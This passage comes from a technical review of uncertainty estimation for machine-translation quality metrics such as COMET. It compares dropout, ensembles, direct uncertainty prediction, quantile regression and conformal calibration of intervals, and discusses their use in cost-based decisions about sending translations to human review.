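Experiments in other fields are mostly discouraging. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports that no existing method separated the two kinds of uncertainty, and that the estimates of the two correlated at 0.78 or more. De Jong and colleagues object that such a correlation proves little, since hard examples can be both noisy and unfamiliar, so they varied the amount of training data and the share of wrong labels independently. The approach that adds two variances failed this test too, because its estimate of model uncertainty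 rose strongly with label noise. A large image-recognition ensemble trained from scratch did better, as label noise hardly affected its estimate of model uncertainty. But when they fine-tuned an ensemble from one pretrained network, each estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the wrong source of uncertainty. Their tests involved classification rather than scoring, but COMET also starts from a pretrained network.

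Part of the difficulty is in how model uncertainty and data uncertainty are defined. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of model uncertainty, the part that more data removes, conflicts with the usual way of measuring it. In Young's example, all the training data comes from one region and contains no information about another. More data from the first region doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the second, but a single observation from the second removes it. Similarly, a metric trained on news might learn nothing about medical text from another million news segments but a great deal from a few medical ones. A developer therefore needs to know which data would reduce the uncertainty. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) adds that whether uncertainty is assigned to the model or the data depends on how the model will be used.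 Disagreement within an ensemble counts as model uncertainty if one member will do the scoring, but as part of data uncertainty if the whole ensemble acts as a single model.

Extra human labels have given more promising results. In experiments on text, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) used a separate output for data uncertainty, with its own supervision. Removing that output lowered the correlation with human disagreement from about 0.78 to 0.36, and disagreement within the ensemble could not make up for the loss. This supports the idea behind the KL loss. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows that two labels per input are enough to estimate model uncertainty in regression. If a model already knows how the scores for an input are distributed, seeing one score should not change its prediction of the next, so any change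 indicates missing knowledge. MQM data with several annotators per segment would allow the same test for translation metrics.

### The 2025 re-run

Zouhar and colleagues set aside the source of the uncertainty and asked how cheaply a metric can predict its errors. Their Instant Confidence COMET outputs a score μ and an expected error ê in one run, with the loss

L = (y − μ)² + β(|y − μ| − ê)²

The weight β sets the importance of the error prediction. The second term trains ê but doesn't adjust μ directly, so it doesn't directly push the model toward scores whose errors are easy to predict. Martins and colleagues trained on WMT data from 2019 to 2022 and tested without references on 116,000 segments from 2023 in eight language pairs.

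| Method | Model runs | Accuracy correlation | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COMET | 1 | 0.327 | – |
| Instant Confidence, β = 0.7 | 1 | 0.326 | 0.228 |
| DUP | 2 | 0.327 | 0.216 |
| DUP without the first model's score | 2 | 0.327 | 0.135 |
| Dropout | 100 | 0.281 | 0.333 |

Dropout was one of the weakest methods in 2022 but had the highest error correlation in the re-run. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The re-run used no references, which removed one of the main sources of noise that the 2022 methods had learned to detect. DUP was no longer trained on the test campaign and had to predict errors in a later year's data. The two studies also used different versions of COMET, and Zouhar and colleagues could not reproduce the heteroscedastic model. They attributed its accuracy of 0.247 and error correlation of 0.206 to a failed replication, not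 to the method. The re-run can't show whether that model beats dropout.

Dropout's correlation of 0.333 is also with the errors of its own scores, which are less accurate than ordinary COMET's. Most of that correlation disappeared when the scores came from ordinary COMET instead. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that a worse model's errors may be easier to predict. The 2022 results with BLEURT fit this suggestion, because BLEURT was less than half as accurate as COMET and its error correlations were much higher.

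The 2022 results favour the heteroscedastic model for developers who use references and have recent human scores of the right type. It takes little compute and can also flag bad references. Without references, Instant Confidence is the better-supported choice for large volumes, because it needs only one run and keeps COMET's accuracy. Dropout makes sense for small volumes, or where there are no suitable human scores to train on, provided the loss of accuracy is acceptable. None of the methods has been shown to reliably detect when a new domain needs new training data.

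### Predicting the metric's own final score

Early-Exit COMET, from the same 2025 paper, avoids annotators' noise by changing the error it predicts. COMET's language model has 24 layers, and this version produces a score after each one and predicts how far that score is from the one after the last layer. That error doesn't depend on human scores, so it reflects only computation the metric has yet to do.

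The metric stops early if the predicted difference is small enough. With half the computation, its correlation with human scores fell only from 0.309 to 0.292, but even the full version had a lower correlation than ordinary COMET (0.327).

Zouhar and colleagues also used these predictions to pick the best of 200 candidate translations. They score every candidate with the first layer, then repeatedly run one more layer on the candidate whose current score plus an allowance for uncertainty is highest. With candidates from beam search and 55% of the full computation, this procedure found the top-scoring translation 78% of the time, compared with 55% for fully scoring a random subset with the same amount of computation.

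## Checking the intervals and acting on them

The 2021 and 2022 papers tested coverage only as an average over 100 confidence levels. In 2024, Zerva and Martins tested it at the 90% level alone. They trained COMET on direct assessment (DA) scores from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on the 2020 scores for 16 language pairs. They measured the coverage of the raw intervals, then measured it again after the 2021 variance correction and after conformal prediction, which multiplies the width of every interval by the same factor.

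| Method | Raw | After variance correction | After conformal prediction | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 23.8% | 66.6% | 90.0% | 8.08 |
| Ensemble | 29.1% | 66.2% | 91.3% | 6.99 |
| Heteroscedastic | 82.0% | 68.3% | 89.9% | 1.28 |
| DUP | 86.0% | 66.1% | 89.9% | 1.11 |
| Quantile regression | 77.8% | – | 90.2% | 1.29 |

Raw dropout and ensemble intervals are far too narrow, as expected, because these methods measure only how much COMET's own scores vary. The heteroscedastic model and direct uncertainty prediction (DUP) learn from actual errors and come close to 90% coverage without correction. Oddly, the variance correction improved dropout and ensembles but made the heteroscedastic model and DUP worse.

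### A conflict with the 2022 results

The corrected coverage figures do not fit the calibration errors (ECE) that Zerva and colleagues reported two years earlier for the same 16 language pairs, which were 0.016 for dropout and 0.014 for DUP. Coverage can't fall as the confidence level rises, because a 90% interval contains the 80% interval for the same segment. If dropout's 90% intervals cover only 66.6% of human scores, its coverage is at most 66.6% at every level between 67% and 90%. The gaps over that range alone add

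(0.90 − 0.666)² / 2 ≈ 0.027

to the ECE, which is already well above 0.016. For DUP the minimum is 0.028, twice the reported value.

The two set-ups must therefore differ in some way that affects the results. In 2022 the team used 80% of the 2020 data for calibration and averaged the results over language pairs. In 2024 they drew random calibration samples evenly from the pairs and pooled the test segments. The averaging probably isn't the cause, since an average ECE of 0.016 implies an average coverage of at least 72% at the 90% level. Zerva and Martins suggest that minimising ECE is a poor way to reach a particular coverage. They are right, because the fit can become less accurate at the 90% level in order to be more accurate at other levels, but this doesn't explain why the two papers disagree, and the 2024 paper doesn't discuss the disagreement.

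One possible explanation is that the corrected intervals were ±σ instead of ±1.64σ. A Gaussian has 68% of its probability within one standard deviation of the mean, so well-calibrated variances would then produce almost exactly these figures. In the first version of the paper, released in June 2023, Zerva and Martins also reported 69.0% for a symmetric form of quantile regression after correction, although the figure is 49.0% in the 2024 version. This explanation is a guess, but until someone settles the matter, the 66% to 68% figures are weak evidence against the variance correction.

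### Resizing intervals to a chosen coverage

Split conformal prediction needs a trained metric, a measure of its uncertainty, and a set of human-scored segments that the metric was not trained on. For 90% coverage, it works as follows.

1. For each of the n held-out segments, take the half-width δ of the raw interval (1.64σ for a Gaussian) and divide the metric's error by it: s = |y − μ| / δ. A value above 1 means that the raw interval missed the human score.
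2. Sort the n values from smallest to largest.
3. Take the value in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. This is the factor q.
4. Give each new segment the interval μ ± qδ.

With 999 held-out segments, q is the 900th smallest value of s. If the new segment comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its own s is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. In 900 of those places, s is no larger than q and the interval contains the human score, which gives the 90% guarantee. With n held-out segments, the probability of coverage lies between 90% and 90% + 1/(n + 1). The argument requires only exchangeability, which means that the order in which the segments arrive carries no information. It holds even if the errors aren't Gaussian or the metric is poor.

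Suppose dropout gives a raw 90% interval of 0.40 ± 0.10. Dropout's factor of 8.08 widens it to 0.40 ± 0.81, while DUP's factor would widen it only to 0.40 ± 0.11. In practice, though, dropout starts with much narrower intervals. The June 2023 figures imply an average raw interval of about ±0.16 for dropout and ±1.09 for DUP. After resizing, the averages are ±1.31 and ±1.24.

Dropout's intervals are too narrow overall, and the factors show that some segments with narrow intervals must also have very large errors. If dropout's errors were Gaussian and all larger than predicted by the same proportion, a factor of 5.4 would correct its raw coverage of 23.8%, but the actual factor is 8.08. For DUP, the same calculation gives 1.11, which is the factor Zerva and Martins found.

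Random uncertainties would do just as well on coverage, as with the recalibration that Levi and colleagues tested, so coverage can't show which method is best. Width is more informative. In the June 2023 version, the average full width after resizing was 2.30 for the heteroscedastic model, 2.41 for quantile regression, 2.49 for DUP, 2.63 for dropout and 3.07 for the ensemble. Even 2.30 is wide, given that each annotator's standardized DA scores have a standard deviation of 1. Zerva and Martins don't compare these intervals with equal-width ones, which would have the same guarantee, so it is unclear how much any method gains by varying the width.

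Average width after resizing is a safer guide to choosing a method than the factor q. Zerva and Martins propose the factor as a quick way to choose, since on COMET the methods with low factors also have the higher error correlations. But the factor depends on the scale of the raw intervals, so doubling every raw width would halve q and leave the final intervals unchanged. On BLEURT, two methods with nearly equal error correlations have very different factors. Dropout has a factor of 38.72 and a correlation of 0.29, while the heteroscedastic model has a factor of 1.31 and a correlation of 0.28.

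### Intervals that need not be symmetric

Quantile regression was new to translation metrics. It trains COMET to predict three points for each segment: the values below which 5%, 50% and 95% of human scores should fall. For a share τ, a human score y and a prediction ŷ, the "pinball" loss is

L = (1 − τ)(ŷ − y) if ŷ is too high, and τ(y − ŷ) if it is too low.

With τ = 0.05, the loss is 0.95 for a prediction that is too high by 1 and 0.05 for one that is too low by 1. Training therefore lowers the prediction until about 5% of human scores lie below it. With τ = 0.95, the two losses are swapped.

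The middle prediction serves as the score, and the interval can extend further on one side of it than on the other. If the three predictions are −0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the half-widths are 1.2 below and 0.5 above, and multiplying both by 1.29 widens the interval to run from −1.25 to 0.95. An uneven interval suits a translation that reads well but may contain a serious mistake, because its true quality could be far below the score but not far above it.

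On COMET, quantile regression had the highest error correlation of the five methods (0.34, against 0.27 for DUP). Without references, its correlation fell to 0.20, behind DUP and the heteroscedastic model. Quantile regression balanced interval width and coverage well for coverage targets of 80% or more, but less well below that. A developer who wants a different confidence level has to train new quantiles, whereas a predicted variance gives an interval at any level.

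Zerva and Martins also tried an uncertainty measure that needs no reference translations or extra training. They score the translation against the source, swap the two texts, score again, and use the difference between the scores as the uncertainty. Its correlation with error was only 0.13, but that was higher than dropout's −0.11 and the ensemble's 0.02 in the same test.

### Who gets the 90%

The guarantee applies to the average over all segments, so coverage can be much lower for particular groups. With one factor for all 16 language pairs, the dropout intervals covered too many scores for translations out of English and too few for translations into English. Calculating a separate factor for each pair removed most of the imbalance.

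| Language pair | Dropout, one factor | Dropout, own factor | DUP, one factor | DUP, own factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-Chinese | 98.3% | 89.0% | 94.5% | 89.6% |
| English-German | 97.1% | 90.2% | 92.7% | 89.3% |
| Russian-English | 82.8% | 89.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| Tamil-English | 80.9% | 90.1% | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| Pashto-English | 85.4% | 89.9% | 78.6% | 90.7% |

The heteroscedastic model was the most even to begin with, ranging from 86.2% to 94.3% across the 16 pairs.

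Coverage varied more with predicted quality. Dropout's coverage fell below 50% for segments that COMET scored below about −1.5, although such segments are rare. Coverage was also low where dropout's estimated uncertainty was low. For numerical properties like these, Zerva and Martins sort the held-out segments by the property, divide them into groups, and calculate a factor for each group. A new segment gets the factor of its group. This brought coverage close to 90% across the range of predicted quality and of estimated uncertainty. Coverage had varied little with sentence length and grammatical complexity, and where coverage is already even, grouping segments this way can make it slightly worse.

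Grouping segments by predicted quality does not ensure that the intervals cover the human scores of bad translations. In the June 2023 version, Zerva and Martins grouped the held-out segments by human score instead. A new segment has no human score, so they used COMET's prediction to choose its group. Coverage of very poor translations rose but stayed far below 90%. They suspected that segments were being assigned to the wrong groups because of the predictions.

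Some of this shortfall is unavoidable. If a metric has a correlation of 0.5 with human scores and its 90% intervals are exactly right given what it can observe, those intervals would still cover only about 43% of the human scores that are two standard deviations below average. Translations end up in that group partly because they are worse than the metric would predict from its inputs. A more accurate metric can fix this, but better calibration can't.

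Grouping also requires more labelled data. Zerva and Martins require at least 100 segments per group (200 in the earlier version), so sixteen language pairs with five quality levels each would need at least 8,000 human scores. Small groups make the factor less reliable. With 1,000 held-out segments, the factor's coverage on new text is typically within about one percentage point of 90%, but with 100 segments it is typically off by about three. A company that groups by predicted quality can save some effort by scoring all its translations automatically and paying annotators only for the groups that are short of examples.

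Grouping does not help if the new text is unlike the held-out text. The 2024 tests don't cover this case, because the calibration and test segments are random samples from one campaign, so the main assumption of conformal prediction roughly holds by design. Giovannotti (2023) examined the problem in *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions*. According to Zerva and Martins, this study built intervals from a segment's nearest neighbours in the data, beat a fixed-variance baseline, and showed that performance depends on whether the assumption holds. It did not report coverage.

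### Deciding what to send to a person

Calibration matters most when a company compares risk with a fixed threshold. If a review costs €2 and a bad translation that reaches a customer costs €20, a review that catches every problem pays for itself whenever the risk is above 10%. For the translation with a score of 0.40, if anything below zero counts as bad, dropout's raw interval of ±0.10 implies a risk of almost zero, so the company publishes. The resized interval of ±0.81 implies a standard deviation of 0.49 and a risk of 21%. The expected loss from publishing is about €4.20, so the company should pay €2 for the review.

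The second reader could also be a larger translation model, but then its mistakes also add to the expected loss. If its translation still carries an 8% risk, using it lowers the expected loss by €2.60, so it is worth using only if it costs less than that.

Multiplying every σ by the same factor leaves the ranking by risk unchanged, so it makes no difference if the company simply reviews the 100 riskiest translations. Separate factors for each language pair do change the ranking. With a single factor, dropout's intervals cover 80.9% of Tamil-English scores and 97.1% of English-German ones, so the Tamil-English translations look safer than they are and too many English-German ones go to reviewers.

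Calculating risk with a Gaussian also requires stronger assumptions than conformal prediction guarantees, since q calibrates coverage at one level, not the shape of the whole distribution. A company that worries only about bad translations can instead calibrate only the lower end of the interval, using (μ − y)/δ in place of |y − μ|/δ. It then publishes a translation only if the lower end is above the quality threshold. With a 90% guarantee, at most 10% of all translations are both bad and published, on average. The share of bad translations among those published can be higher, up to 20% if the company publishes half of all translations.

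How well any such rule works depends on how well the metric separates good translations from bad ones. Garland and Berger (2026) measure this with ROC curves in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*. For every possible threshold, an ROC curve shows the share of faulty segments that the metric flags and the share of error-free segments that it flags by mistake. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the metric ranks a randomly chosen faulty segment as worse than a randomly chosen error-free one, so guessing gives 0.5.

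They tested quality estimation on translations from the 2023 WMT campaign. On Chinese-English, MetricX-23-QE had an AUC of 0.813 for the weakest of three translation systems and 0.721 for the strongest. On English-German, GEMBA-MQM, which uses a language model as the judge, fell from 0.833 to 0.690. Better translation systems leave errors that are harder to find, so a threshold that worked for one system may not work for its replacement. But AUC depends only on the ranking, so it can't show whether a stated risk of 10% is correct. A company that uses a cost threshold needs to check both the ranking and the stated risks.

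### Confidence in a translation and confidence in a score

Language models that translate also give signs of confidence through the probabilities they assign to words. These probabilities show how likely the model rates each word relative to other words, while an evaluator's interval shows how far its quality score may be from a human's. Two equally good synonyms may each get a probability of about 0.5, even though both are correct.

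Quality estimation scores and translation model probabilities can complement each other. In *M2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that two large quality estimation models often gave high scores to fluent translations that omitted or invented part of the content. The scores were most erratic when a translation kept between 30% and 80% of the source's meaning, as judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Over the same range, the average log-probability from a translation model, GemmaX2-28-9B, rose steadily as translations kept more of the meaning. A translation with a high quality score and an unusually low probability may therefore be worth checking.

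A language model can also state its confidence in words. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) had two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, translate from English into five languages and then rate their confidence in each word or token. The researchers requested the ratings in a separate prompt without telling the models that the translations were their own, so the test resembles judging more than introspection. Each rating estimates whether a word is right, with no indication of how reliable that estimate is.

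The models found few of the errors that human annotators had marked. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged between 0.10 and 0.17 depending on how they were asked, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for random labels. Token probability and entropy (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens) did about equally well, at 0.12 to 0.13, but correlated little or not at all with the stated confidence.

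Stated confidence was better calibrated when the models chose from labels such as "fairly certain" than when they gave numbers. For single words, the average calibration error with labels was 0.12 for Aya23 and 0.09 for Llama3-70B, compared with 0.26 and 0.24 with numbers. Entropy had the lowest errors, 0.06 and 0.05, but as with equal-width intervals, being well calibrated doesn't make it good at finding mistakes.

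Split conformal prediction would also work for a language model that scores whole translations. The raw uncertainty could be either the model's stated confidence or the spread of its repeated scores. The developer would still need human scores for a few hundred similar translations.
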